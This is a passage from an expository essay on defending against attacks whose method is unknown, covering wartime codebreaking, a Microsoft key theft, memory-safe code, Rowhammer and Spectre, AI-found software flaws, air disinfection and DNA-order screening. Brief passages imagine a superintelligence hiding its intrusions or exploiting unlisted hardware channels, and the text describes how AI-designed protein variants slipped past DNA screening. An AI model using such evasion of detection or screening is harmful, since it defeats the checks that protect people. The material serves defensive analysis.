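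Codebreaking also contributed to the losses. British and American codebreakers were reading much of the U-boats' radio traffic, which the Germans encrypted with the Enigma machine. The German navy investigated several times whether the enemy had broken its cipher. Each time it concluded that the cipher was safe and blamed the losses on radar, radio direction-finding or spies. These explanations were believable because some were partly true. Even if the navy had understood the new radar at once, the codebreakers could still have told the Allies where many of the boats were. The general public learned about the codebreaking only in the 1970s.

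The navy had defences that didn't depend on the right explanation. On 24 May 1943 Admiral Karl Dönitz, its commander, withdrew his boats from the main convoy routes in the North Atlantic. This saved boats but let the convoys through. A precaution with a smaller drawback had worked the year before. In February 1942 the U-boats started using an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, which shut out the Allied codebreakers for about ten months. The navy had improved the machine without believing that anyone had broken the old one. If it had replaced its cipher regularly, the Allies would have had to keep starting again.

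### A stolen key that nobody could trace

In May and June 2023, a group of hackers that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the attack. The board was an American government body of officials and private experts that investigated major computer attacks.

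The State Department noticed first, on 15 June, when a rule its staff had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised an alarm about unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that the department could use only because it paid Microsoft for a premium licence. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

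Microsoft assumed at first that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected somebody's computer. On 26 June it found that they had forged tokens, the digital passes that Microsoft issues when users log in. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key so that its other systems can check that the token is genuine, and the hackers had signed theirs with a Microsoft key from 2016. Tokens signed with that key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let them open the mailboxes of businesses and governments too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to almost any account on Microsoft's email service.

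By 27 June Microsoft had cancelled the key and all the tokens that depended on it. The hackers almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that they had lost their old way in. But a more careful attacker might have pretended to have lost access while still using another route.

Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft came up with 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it, and that the hackers had a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. It assigned a team to each hypothesis to try to prove how the theft happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Nine months later the teams were still working, and Microsoft lacked the logs that might have settled the question.

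But the defenders didn't need the answer to stop the hackers from reading more email. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists several measures that would have prevented the intrusion or limited it:

- replacing signing keys regularly, so that a key from 2016 would not have worked in 2023
- raising an alarm when a key in use was too old
- rejecting consumer keys for business and government accounts
- checking for tokens that Microsoft's own systems could not have produced

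All of these measures would have worked whether an insider, a hacker or a quantum computer had obtained the key. Microsoft also knew about the most important one, retiring old keys. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed this. Later that year it stopped replacing its consumer keys altogether, because the manual process had contributed to a major outage.

In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its keys into more secure hardware and now replaced them automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes such improvements as protection against the routes Microsoft suspects the hackers used. Such hardware signs tokens without letting the key out, so it would stop most ways of copying a key from a computer's memory. It would not stop a quantum computer that calculated the key from public information. Automatic replacement would still help,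 because the attacker would have to repeat the calculation for every new key.

Without an explanation for the theft, Microsoft still could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys, or be sure that it had closed the hole through which they took this one. For this reason, the Cyber Safety Review Board considers losing a key by unknown means far more serious than losing one by known means.

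Microsoft also published an explanation before it had the evidence. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably been in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system crashes. The hackers could have reached this copy through an engineer's account they had broken into in 2021. The post also listed a fix for the fault that had supposedly let the key into the copy (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the board in November, but didn't correct the post until the following March, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. For six months, customers had judged their own risks by an explanation that might be false. This did less damage than the German navy's mistake, because Microsoft kept investigating and had already made repairs that didn't depend on the explanation being right.

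### How often investigators can't find the way in

Storm-0558 was unusually serious, but investigators often fail to find out how an intrusion began. The *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, says that Mandiant could not determine the attacker's entry route in 34% of the 2024 intrusions it investigated for clients. It suggests that poor logging and detection were partly to blame. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers the following year, says that attackers exploited a software flaw to get in in 32% of the cases where investigators identified the route, so this figure doesn't update the 34%.

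That figure covers only the cases Mandiant investigated. Companies may be more likely to call in outside experts when an intrusion is serious or confusing, which would make the figure too high for intrusions in general. The sample also leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, all of which remain unexplained.

Investigators can also name the route an attacker took without being able to explain much. Mandiant's category of stolen credentials typically includes cases where the first sign of trouble is the attacker logging in with a valid password. Sophos (2026), a report from another security company, says investigators often lack some or all of the logs and can often say only that somebody compromised the credentials. They may not know who stole the password, when, or how.

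Many of these gaps remain because the records no longer exist. Mandiant describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that used a program called BRICKSTORM to keep access to its victims' networks. The intrusions went undiscovered for 393 days on average, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. In an average case, such a victim would have lost the evidence of how the hackers got in about ten months before it began to investigate. Even 360 days of logs would not have covered the start of the intrusion.

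Some attackers also destroy the evidence themselves. Mandiant investigated a group, probably working for a government, that removed its logins from the records, changed the dates on files and ran its programs only in memory, so that little remained on disk. The group went undetected for several years. None of these methods would have puzzled a good engineer. A superintelligence could do the same, and probably better, so its victims might be unable to explain an attack even if it used ordinary methods.

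Copying logs to a separate, protected system makes such tampering harder, because an intruder who erases records on one machine would have to break into another to erase the copies. An alarm that goes off when a machine stops sending logs can alert defenders that someone may have switched them off. Both precautions are useful against intruders in general.

### An attack that may not have happened

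From late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Havana reported sudden sounds or a feeling of pressure in the head, often coming from one direction. Dizziness, headaches and trouble concentrating followed. Officials in other countries later reported similar episodes, and the total number of reports passed a thousand. The American government calls them *anomalous health incidents*, and newspapers call them Havana syndrome.

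People disagree about whether there is anything to defend against in the case of Havana syndrome. Two biologists matched a recording of the supposed weapon to the call of a Caribbean cricket. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, thought in 2020 that pulsed radio energy was the most plausible explanation for some cases. American intelligence agencies jointly judged in March 2023 that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible. A year later, the National Institutes of Health compared about eighty patients' brain scans with healthy people's and found no significant differences.

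The intelligence agencies revised their assessment in January 2025. Five of the seven still thought it very unlikely that a foreign actor was responsible. The sixth saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon to harm a small number of the people who had reported symptoms. The seventh saw a roughly even chance that such a weapon existed, but thought it unlikely that anybody had used it in the reported cases. In January 2026 CNN reported that the Pentagon had spent more than a year testing a device that emitted pulsed radio waves, which American agents had bought undercover. Some investigators suspected that it was connected to the symptoms, but others in the government were sceptical. A working device would show that such an attack is possible, though not that one took place.

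The method that worked for Snow is very hard to use for Havana syndrome. He could compare victims with their neighbours because everybody could agree on who had died of cholera. Nobody has a reliable test for a victim of Havana syndrome, and its symptoms have many ordinary causes. If, for illustration, one report in a hundred came from a real attack, a random group of eighty patients would include fewer than one real victim on average, and comparing their brain scans would show nothing.

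The State Department withdrew more than half of its staff from Havana in September 2017. This protected the people who left if somebody was attacking them there, whatever the weapon was, but it disrupted the embassy for no reason if nobody was. Medical tests before each posting and instruments to record radio energy would have cost less and made later reports easier to judge. But the instruments would miss an attack that used something other than radio energy, so a negative result could never rule out an attack completely.

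### Which failure did most harm

The lack of an explanation was usually the victims' least harmful problem. The Americans took down the carved seal before they knew how it worked, and Microsoft revoked a stolen key without knowing how the attackers had got it. Both had found a step in the attack, close to the harm, that they could block, as expected from the reply to the pessimists.

Wrong explanations were more dangerous because they gave people a reason to stop looking. The German navy spent months on replacement receivers that couldn't detect the new radar. Its belief that radar and spies explained its losses also helped to hide the codebreaking. Defenders who admit that they don't know have more reason to try several precautions at once, as Microsoft's teams did with their 46 hypotheses.

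But the worst losses came when the victims didn't know they were under attack. In the earlier condition for learning in time, *E* + *B* < *N*, time is measured from when the defenders begin to investigate. In a continuing theft, damage also builds up during *D*, the time before they notice it. The Storm-0558 hackers started on or before 15 May 2023, the State Department noticed on 15 June, and Microsoft had shut them out by 27 June. *D* was therefore at least 31 days, while *E* and *B* together took twelve. A perfect explanation on the first day of the investigation could have shortened the theft by at most those twelve days. The difference was far greater in Moscow, where the seal had been on the wall for seven years and came down as soon as the technicians traced the signal to it.

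Defenders can therefore gain more from alarms and good records than from understanding strange methods better, at least against attackers who want to keep stealing. This is less true against someone who plans a single decisive attack, because the victims may notice nothing until it happens.

We also can't infer from these cases how common inexplicable attacks are. Historians know about the seal because technicians found it, and about the codebreaking because the British government eventually allowed people to write about it. An attack that nobody noticed would not be in any archive, and the record of one that people noticed but could never explain might look much like the file on Havana syndrome.

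## Computer attacks: closing whole classes of flaw, and channels nobody had listed

Microsoft retired a stolen key to shut out one group of hackers. Programmers can sometimes go further and write software in which a whole class of mistakes can't occur, so it no longer matters who might have exploited one or how. These are among the clearest successes of the channel reply, but computing also has some of the clearest examples of routes that defenders had left off their list.

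### Ruling out a family of errors

A running program keeps its data in a long row of numbered memory cells. If a programmer reserves ten cells for a name and forgets to check the length, a longer name spills into the cells that follow and overwrites whatever the program kept there, such as the record of whether the user has logged in. Other programs keep using a stretch of memory after giving it back, when it may already hold something else. Both are *memory-safety* errors. The older languages C and C++ rely on the programmer to avoid them, and most operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++.

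A patch repairs one such mistake. In a post about its Android phone software, Google (2024) describes how the industry went on to make the mistakes harder to exploit, and later to search for them by *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Both helped, but programmers kept adding new mistakes of the same kind.

A memory-safe language prevents this kind of mistake from being exploited. Google writes much of its new low-level Android code in one called Rust. A Rust program normally checks that the eleventh cell belongs to the name before writing to it, and stops if it doesn't. The compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine instructions, also tracks which part of the program owns each stretch of memory, and rejects code that might use memory after giving it back. These checks don't depend on what an attacker would have done with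 the mistake, so an exploit that relied on one would fail even if nobody could explain how it worked.

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. That share fell to 24% in 2024 and, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't fall simply because other flaws multiplied.

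Android now contains about five million lines of Rust. Google has found one memory-safety flaw in that code, and found it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is little to base an estimate on, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if Google's engineers have missed five others, the density would be 1.2 per million, more than 800 times lower than in the C and C++.

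The flaw was in the roughly 4% of the Rust code that programmers have marked *unsafe*, usually because it deals directly with hardware or with code in another language. Some of Rust's guarantees don't hold there. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a memory error in the unsafe part of a program written in a memory-safe language, but could not turn it into a working attack. Closing the class therefore still leaves some methods of attack possible, but engineers know which 4% of the code to search for them.

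Most of Android's code is still in the old languages, and Google doesn't plan to rewrite all of it, because flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the density of flaws in code that is *t* years old is proportional to e^(−*t*/λ). In Google's simulation λ is 2.5 years, so new code has e², or about 7.4, times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A wider study of open-source software suggests a slower decline, by a factor of about 3.4 in five years.

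A more capable attacker could make this calculation wrong. The lifetimes measure how long flaws survived against human reviewers and fuzzers. A flaw that those methods can't find remains until someone more capable finds it. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined a decade of public vulnerability records and found that reports of severe flaws at least ten years old, in widely used code, became several times more common in 2026.

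So this class of flaw is nearly gone from new code but remains in old code until somebody rewrites it. Google has started with some of the most exposed pieces. According to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*, it has added a Rust component for reading internet address lookups to the phone's modem, where the rest of the code is tens of megabytes of C and C++.

### Proving that code does what it should

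Rust can't stop a program from accepting the wrong password, because the language doesn't define what a login should do. To rule out that kind of mistake, somebody has to write down exactly what the program should do. In *formal verification*, engineers write this specification mathematically and then prove that the code can do only what the specification allows. The proof covers every input, not just the sample that testers try.

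The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) published what was, to their knowledge, the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The seL4 project points out that the proof also rules out several familiar classes of error, including buffer overflows like the overlong name.

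The result has the form of a conditional. If assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on all hold, the kernel does only what its specification allows. An attacker therefore has to make one of the assumptions false, or find some harm that the specification permits. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions, of which these are the most important here:

- The hardware works as the mathematical model of it predicts.
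- About 340 lines of hand-written machine-level code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a proper state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor don't misbehave.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The project states that the last assumption is false. The proof covers the places where the kernel stores data, but not the information that one program can leak to another through how long operations take. Its conclusion that secrets don't leak holds only for the channels in the model.

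Such a list is useful to defenders because they can work through it and shorten it. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, and the developers have since removed that assumption on some processors by verifying the compiler's output. A careful engineer can review 340 lines of code, but the single item "the hardware works" covers a processor with billions of transistors and all the memory attached to it. Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown, some of the best-known hidden channels in computing, all came from the hardware.

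### Rowhammer

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. As manufacturers packed the cells closer together, opening one row again and again could make cells in the rows beside it lose their charge before the next refresh, flipping bits that no program had written to. Manufacturers knew of such disturbances as a reliability problem and tested for them. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, showed that an ordinary program could cause the flips deliberately. They succeeded with 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

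Computers keep programs apart on the assumption that a program can change only the memory it has permission to write to. Rowhammer lets a program change another program's memory by using its own. This can happen even if the Rust compiler works correctly and the proof of seL4 contains no errors, because both depend on memory keeping what a program stores in it, and chips vulnerable to Rowhammer may not. In 2015 researchers at Google showed that an attacker could use the effect to take control of a computer.

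Nobody needed long to understand Rowhammer once it was in front of them. Kim and colleagues described the cause in the same paper and proposed a defence against the whole class. Whenever the chip opens a row, it should occasionally refresh the neighbouring rows too, at random. Suppose that each opening gives a particular neighbour a one in 2,000 chance of a refresh. The chance that it goes through 50,000 openings without one is

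(1 − 1/2,000)^50,000,

or about one in 72 billion. The attacker can't improve these odds by choosing a cleverer order in which to open the rows.

Manufacturers mostly chose a cheaper defence, a circuit meant to detect suspicious rows, and kept its workings secret. In 2020 researchers got past these circuits in DDR4, then the standard kind of memory. In September 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google tested fifteen SK Hynix modules of DDR4's successor, DDR5, and flipped bits in all of them. As with KataGo and the cyclic attack, the defenders understood the class of attack but had built a defence that stopped only part of it.

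Random refreshing would have needed revision as well. By 2020 researchers had found chips in which opening a row about 5,000 times was enough to flip a bit in a neighbouring row. If each opening has a one in 2,000 chance of refreshing the neighbour, the neighbour goes through 5,000 openings without a refresh about 8% of the time. In 2023 another team showed that holding a row open for longer also disturbs the rows beside it, so an attacker needs far fewer openings. A chip that only counts openings would miss this. Engineers can still close this class of flaw, but they have to define it by the disturbance between neighbouring cells rather than by how the first attackers caused it.

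### Spectre and Meltdown

Fast processors save time through *speculative execution*. When a program reaches a point where it can branch and the processor can't yet determine which branch it will take, the processor starts running the more likely one. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, and programmers had long treated the discarded work as though it had never happened. But the work may have brought data into the cache, a small store that the processor can read quickly. A program can time its own reads to learn what is in the cache, and so learn something about the discarded work.

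In Meltdown, the processor briefly works with data that a program has no permission to read, before it blocks the access. In Spectre, the attacker influences the processor's guesses so that another program processes its own secrets in work that the processor later discards. Both attacks leave traces in the cache.

Researchers announced the two attacks in January 2018. Mainstream processors had used speculative execution since the mid-1990s, and cryptographers had shown in the mid-2000s that cache timing could reveal secret keys. Both parts of the channel were therefore public for more than ten years before anyone is known to have combined them. Several teams then did so independently within months of one another. Several researchers had also discovered differential cryptanalysis independently.

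This is strong evidence for the pessimists' view of hidden channels. For about twenty years, anyone who made the connection could have read secrets from many of the world's computers, as long as they could run a program on them. Some of those computers might have been running software proved correct. The victims would probably never have known, because reading memory this way leaves no trace in ordinary logs. The researchers could explain the attacks when they announced them, but they had discovered them by experimenting on their own machines. A victim who knew only that a secret had leaked would have found the attack much harder to explain.

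One of the defences supports the other side. In 2017 a team at Graz University of Technology published a way to hide nearly all of the operating system's memory while ordinary programs run. They wanted to stop a lesser leak, which revealed where the operating system kept things in memory. The same change also blocks Meltdown, which the team didn't yet know about, because a program can't use Meltdown to read hidden memory.

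Spectre is harder to close because processors get much of their speed from guessing. Manufacturers understand the channel and could close it completely by stopping the guessing, but they have decided against it because their fastest products would become far slower. They have instead restricted particular kinds of guess, and researchers keep finding variants that get around the restrictions. In May 2025 a team at ETH Zurich showed how to evade some of Intel's protections. In September researchers there described another variant, in which a customer's program on a shared server could read memory belonging to the software that manages the server.

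A proof protects only against attacks through the channels in its model. The developers of seL4 had excluded timing from their claims, so Spectre didn't refute anything they had said. They knew that their list of channels was incomplete, but that gave them no particular reason to examine the processor's discarded guesses. A superintelligence searching the same hardware might well find more channels of this kind, and a proof about the software would not stop it.

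Defenders can take at least one precaution that doesn't depend on a complete list. A bank can keep its secret keys on a machine that runs nobody else's programs. Nearly all versions of Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown require the attacker to run code on the same hardware as the victim. A bank that had taken this precaution in 2010, just because sharing seemed unwise, would have been protected against those versions before any of the three attacks was publicly known. This precaution is impossible for a web browser, which has to run code from strangers' websites.

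### What AI systems have found so far

AI systems now search software for flaws on a large scale, and the results give a first indication of whether they find new kinds of flaw or more examples of the old ones. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May 2026 the company and about fifty partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

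The published examples are known kinds of flaw. Most that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory-safety errors. The OpenBSD flaw combined a missing check with a comparison that goes wrong when the numbers are too far apart. Another flaw had gone unnoticed for sixteen years in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video-processing program. A number that meant "nothing here yet" could also occur as the label of a real part of the picture, so the program confused the two. Human reviewers and fuzzers had missed both flaws, but any programmer can follow the explanations. Mythos Preview also found logic errors, such as ways to get around a login, and mistakes in how programs carry out standard encryption methods.

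People who maintain software have come to the same conclusion. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, and that the company had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the AI tools he has seen find new instances of known kinds of error, and that none has reported a new kind of vulnerability.

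Stenberg's case is also a small test of whether closing a whole class of flaw works against a new kind of attacker. Curl is written in C, which doesn't prevent memory errors, but its programmers have added limits on the size of stored data and checks on every number the program reads. Mythos Preview found no memory-safety flaws in 176,000 lines of code, and its report credits these measures. It reported five vulnerabilities of other kinds, of which Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. The measures may be only part of the reason, because earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes.

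Independent comparisons show a change in the mix of flaws. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), an analysis for the security company Securin, covers 186 publicly recorded flaws found by AI systems. Memory corruption made up 50% or 58% of them (the article gives both figures), compared with just under a fifth of all flaws published in 2026. AI systems may be especially good at finding these errors, but researchers also have a practical reason to look for them, because software tools can confirm a memory error automatically without relying on the AI's judgment.

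Most of these discoveries don't seem to have needed exceptional intelligence. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave less advanced models the source code in which another AI system had found vulnerabilities. Together, the models rediscovered most of the flaws, though no single attempt found most of them. Eleven flaws were missed by every model, even with extra context, and nine of those were in C code.

This evidence that today's AI systems haven't found a new class of software flaw has several weaknesses. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their report in April, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so their details were secret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the data. A catalogue of known weaknesses is also a poor place to look for a new class, because whoever files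 the report has to choose from the existing categories.

Another possible bias is that maintainers may reject reports they can't understand. This matters less for memory errors, because an automatic tool could confirm one that nobody understood. If AI systems were finding many such errors, researchers would probably have noticed. They would not have a tool like this for an entirely new kind of flaw.

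The most serious limitation is that, in the searches Carlini and colleagues describe, the model typically received a program and its source code on an isolated system, with a request to find a vulnerability in that program. Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips, where repeated reading disturbs neighbouring cells, so someone could read every line of Firefox correctly and never discover it. These searches would therefore have found nothing like Rowhammer even if the models were capable of discovering it. To test that ability, researchers would have to let AI systems experiment on real processors and memory chips and look for behaviour that the manuals don't describe.

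Mozilla rejects the prediction that future models will find vulnerabilities that "defy our current comprehension". It argues that Firefox's complexity is limited because people designed it in separate parts so that others could reason about it. This is a good argument about Firefox, but it is weaker for the hardware underneath, where Rowhammer arose from a physical interaction between memory cells that designers had meant to keep separate.

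Even for software, the argument holds only while people can still understand the code, and Mozilla warns that they may lose this ability as AI systems write more of it. Formal proof might help, because a computer can check a proof about code too complicated for anyone to follow. People would then have to understand only the specification and the assumptions, including those about the hardware.

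## Biological attacks: defences that work without identifying the agent

A computer attacker may find a channel that nobody has listed, because a processor can behave in ways that its manual doesn't describe. But a pathogen, whatever its design, can enter a body only through the airways, the gut, the eyes, broken skin or an exchange of fluids. People closed some of these routes before they knew what came through them. Snow had the handle removed from a London water pump, and Semmelweis had his students wash their hands. The channel reply therefore has its longest record in biology, and researchers have measured how well some of the defences work.

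Air is the hardest of these routes to block, because people share it indoors and can't stop breathing it. Defenders can filter it with masks or clean it for everyone in the room. They can also watch for new infections or try to stop attackers from obtaining the DNA they need.

### Why a filter doesn't need to recognise a germ

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, so that the wearer draws air through the filter instead of around it. The filter is a mat of fibres that catches particles when they touch a fibre, so it can stop viruses much smaller than the gaps. Large particles can't follow the air as it bends around a fibre, so they hit it. Air molecules knock very small particles about until they drift into a fibre. The hardest particles to catch are in between, a few tenths of a micrometre across or somewhat smaller, and laboratories test filters with particles of about that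 size. The American N95 standard requires a respirator's filter to stop at least 95% of them. HEPA filters, which many portable air cleaners contain, have to stop 99.97%.

Because the tests are close to the worst case, an attacker who made the particles larger or smaller would mostly make them easier to catch. Whether the filter catches a particle depends on how the particle moves, not on its genes, so the filter works equally well against a virus nobody has seen before.

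A respirator's weak point is its seal. American workplace regulators assume that someone wearing a well-fitting N95 still breathes in about a tenth of the particles in the air, twice as many as the filter alone should let through. Respirators also don't protect people who have taken them off to eat or sleep, or who never had one.

### Cleaning the air with ultraviolet light

Air cleaners and lamps protect everyone in a room without anyone having to act. Hospitals have used ultraviolet lamps against airborne germs for decades, but the usual wavelength, 254 nanometres, can burn skin and eyes, so installers confine the light to the space above people's heads. In one experiment with such lamps, tuberculosis spread from patients to 35% of guinea pigs without the light and 9.5% with it. Far-ultraviolet light, at about 222 nanometres, also kills germs but barely penetrates living cells in the skin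 and eyes, according to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*. Far-ultraviolet lamps can therefore shine on an occupied room.

Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues tested five of these lamps in a sealed chamber about the size of a small bedroom (*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, 2022). They sprayed a common bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, into the air continuously while fresh air replaced the room's volume three times an hour. The number of live bacteria fell by 98.4% in less than five minutes with the lamps at the higher of two main settings, which was within an American exposure limit for skin. It fell by 92% at a lower setting based on a stricter international limit.

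Engineers compare such treatments by asking how much extra fresh air would have the same effect. If ventilation replaces the air *v* times an hour and the lamps work like *e* further replacements, the level of germs settles in proportion to 1/(*v* + *e*). The lamps therefore remove a share *R* = *e*/(*v* + *e*), which gives

*e* = *vR*/(1 − *R*).

With *v* = 3 and *R* = 0.984, *e* is about 184. Eadie and colleagues also calculated how much portable air cleaners would add in the same chamber, and the formula converts their figures into percentages.

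| Treatment added to ordinary ventilation | Equivalent extra air changes per hour | Live germs removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small air cleaner (calculated) | 6.2 | 67% |
| Large air cleaner (calculated) | 15.5 | 84% |
| Five lamps, lower setting (measured) | 35 | 92% |
| Five lamps, higher setting (measured) | 184 | 98.4% |

In laboratory comparisons, the bacterium survived far-ultraviolet light better than influenza and two human coronaviruses did, so the lamps might work even better against those viruses. But some microbes need a larger dose, so the light's effectiveness depends somewhat more on the type of microbe than a filter's does. The air in the chamber was also well mixed, and the lamps could work much worse in a large room with stagnant corners.

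### From the chamber to the care home

Researchers have since tested far-UVC light in occupied rooms. Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues tested it on an airborne mouse virus in a room where staff were cleaning cages (*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, 2024). They measured live virus in the air, which is much easier than counting people who fall ill but is less direct evidence of protection.

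Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tried to do that in twelve Danish care homes over six months. Ten homes carried on as usual, and their residents had 86 hospital-treated infections per 10,000 days of residence. The rate was 10 in a home with lamps in its common rooms, and 59 in a home with lamps in both its common rooms and its residents' bedrooms. After adjusting for age, the researchers estimated reductions of 88% and 31% respectively, although the 31% could easily be due to chance.

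Adding lamps to the bedrooms is unlikely to have made the treatment less effective, and Kristensen and colleagues attribute the pattern to chance or to some unmeasured difference between the homes. They had only one home of each kind and didn't assign the lamps at random. The home with the best result also had its common rooms cleaned every day, while the other home with lamps had them cleaned once a week. The infection count included urinary infections, which people rarely catch from the air. One author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of conventional ultraviolet lamps in common rooms, in which respiratory infections fell by only 9%.

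Even a perfect lamp might produce a disappointing result, because people also infect one another in places without lamps. Suppose that a share *f* of infections happens in treated rooms, and that the treatment divides transmission there by *m*. The share of infections that remains is

1 − *f* + *f*/*m*.

If half of all infections happen in treated rooms, and infections fall in proportion to the germs in the air, lamps that remove 92% of germs leave 54% of infections, and lamps that remove 98.4% leave 51%. Defenders would gain far more by putting ordinary lamps in more rooms than better lamps in the same rooms.

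Far-ultraviolet light can also make ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other substances in the air to form fine particles, so rooms with lamps still need ventilation. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, ran experiments on both in a small conference room. In Denmark, ozone levels were at first too low for the instrument to detect, but the researchers were worried enough to add a fuller study.

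### Noticing an infection that nobody has described

Ordinary laboratory tests are designed to detect microbes that somebody has already described. A PCR test for Covid-19, for instance, copies a chosen stretch of genetic material and gives a negative result if that stretch is absent. In *metagenomic sequencing*, a laboratory reads a large sample of all the genetic material in a swab or in sewage, whatever it came from. An analyst can then notice an unfamiliar sequence, especially if its share of the sample doubles every few days, which most harmless things in sewage don't do.

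The number of people who catch a new infection before the alarm depends on three quantities. If each infection has a chance *q* of showing up in a sample, and analysts want to see it *k* times before they believe it, about *k*/*q* people will have caught it by then. The infection keeps spreading while the samples travel to the laboratory. If that takes *L* days and the number of infections doubles every *d* days, the total at the alarm is about

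(*k*/*q*) × 2^(*L*/*d*).

In an invented example, a programme swabs airline passengers. One infected person in a thousand gives a swab at the right time, and sequencing detects half of those infections, so *q*, the share of infections the programme detects, is 1/2,000. If the analysts want two cases, about 4,000 people will have caught the infection by the time the second positive swab is taken. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay raises the total to 16,000. Cutting the delay by half a week would halve that total, and so would swabbing twice as many passengers.

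Sewage contains material from almost everyone in a city, but this dilutes the genetic material from a new microbe. Suppose that when 1% of people are infected, one genetic fragment in ten million comes from the microbe. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about a hundred of them. If it needs that many to be confident, it won't raise the alarm in a city of ten million until 100,000 people have been infected. Reading ten times as many fragments would lower this to 10,000. The microbe's real share of the fragments varies enormously, because some infections put a lot of genetic material into sewage and others hardly any.

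Monitoring doesn't depend on anyone feeling ill, so it could find an infection that spreads silently. Deciding what to do about it may be harder. Sewage is full of viruses that nobody has studied, and most of them are harmless to people. A new virus that spread quickly without making anyone sick would look like one of these, and a government would have to close schools or hand out respirators on the basis of monitoring data alone. Respirators and lamps already in use would protect people before anyone made that decision.

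### Screening orders for DNA

A DNA sequence that encodes a dangerous protein is harmless until somebody makes the DNA. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, says that every biological threat has to become a physical object first, which gives biology a safeguard that computer security doesn't have to the same degree. Many laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies, which check both the customer and the order. They usually compare the order with a list of known toxins and pathogens, and a person investigates if it resembles something on the list.

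In October 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found a way around this comparison. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. Freely available AI tools can propose a different chain that should fold into much the same shape. Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of such variants of one toxin on a computer and asked two large DNA companies to run them through their screening software, which did not flag them.

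The companies repaired their software within about two weeks, but only against variants of a single toxin. To find out whether the software could now recognise paraphrasing in general, the team extended the test to more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and the rest from viruses. Wittmann and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one of the screening tools flagged only about 23% of the variants before the revision. Afterwards, the tools flagged an average of 72%. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a later review, gives 97%, and Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* says that the revised tools missed about 3%. The figures probably cover different sets of variants. Many of the 70,000 would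 probably not work as proteins, and the team cared mainly about those that scored well on predicted shape. According to Ticong, the revised tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs.

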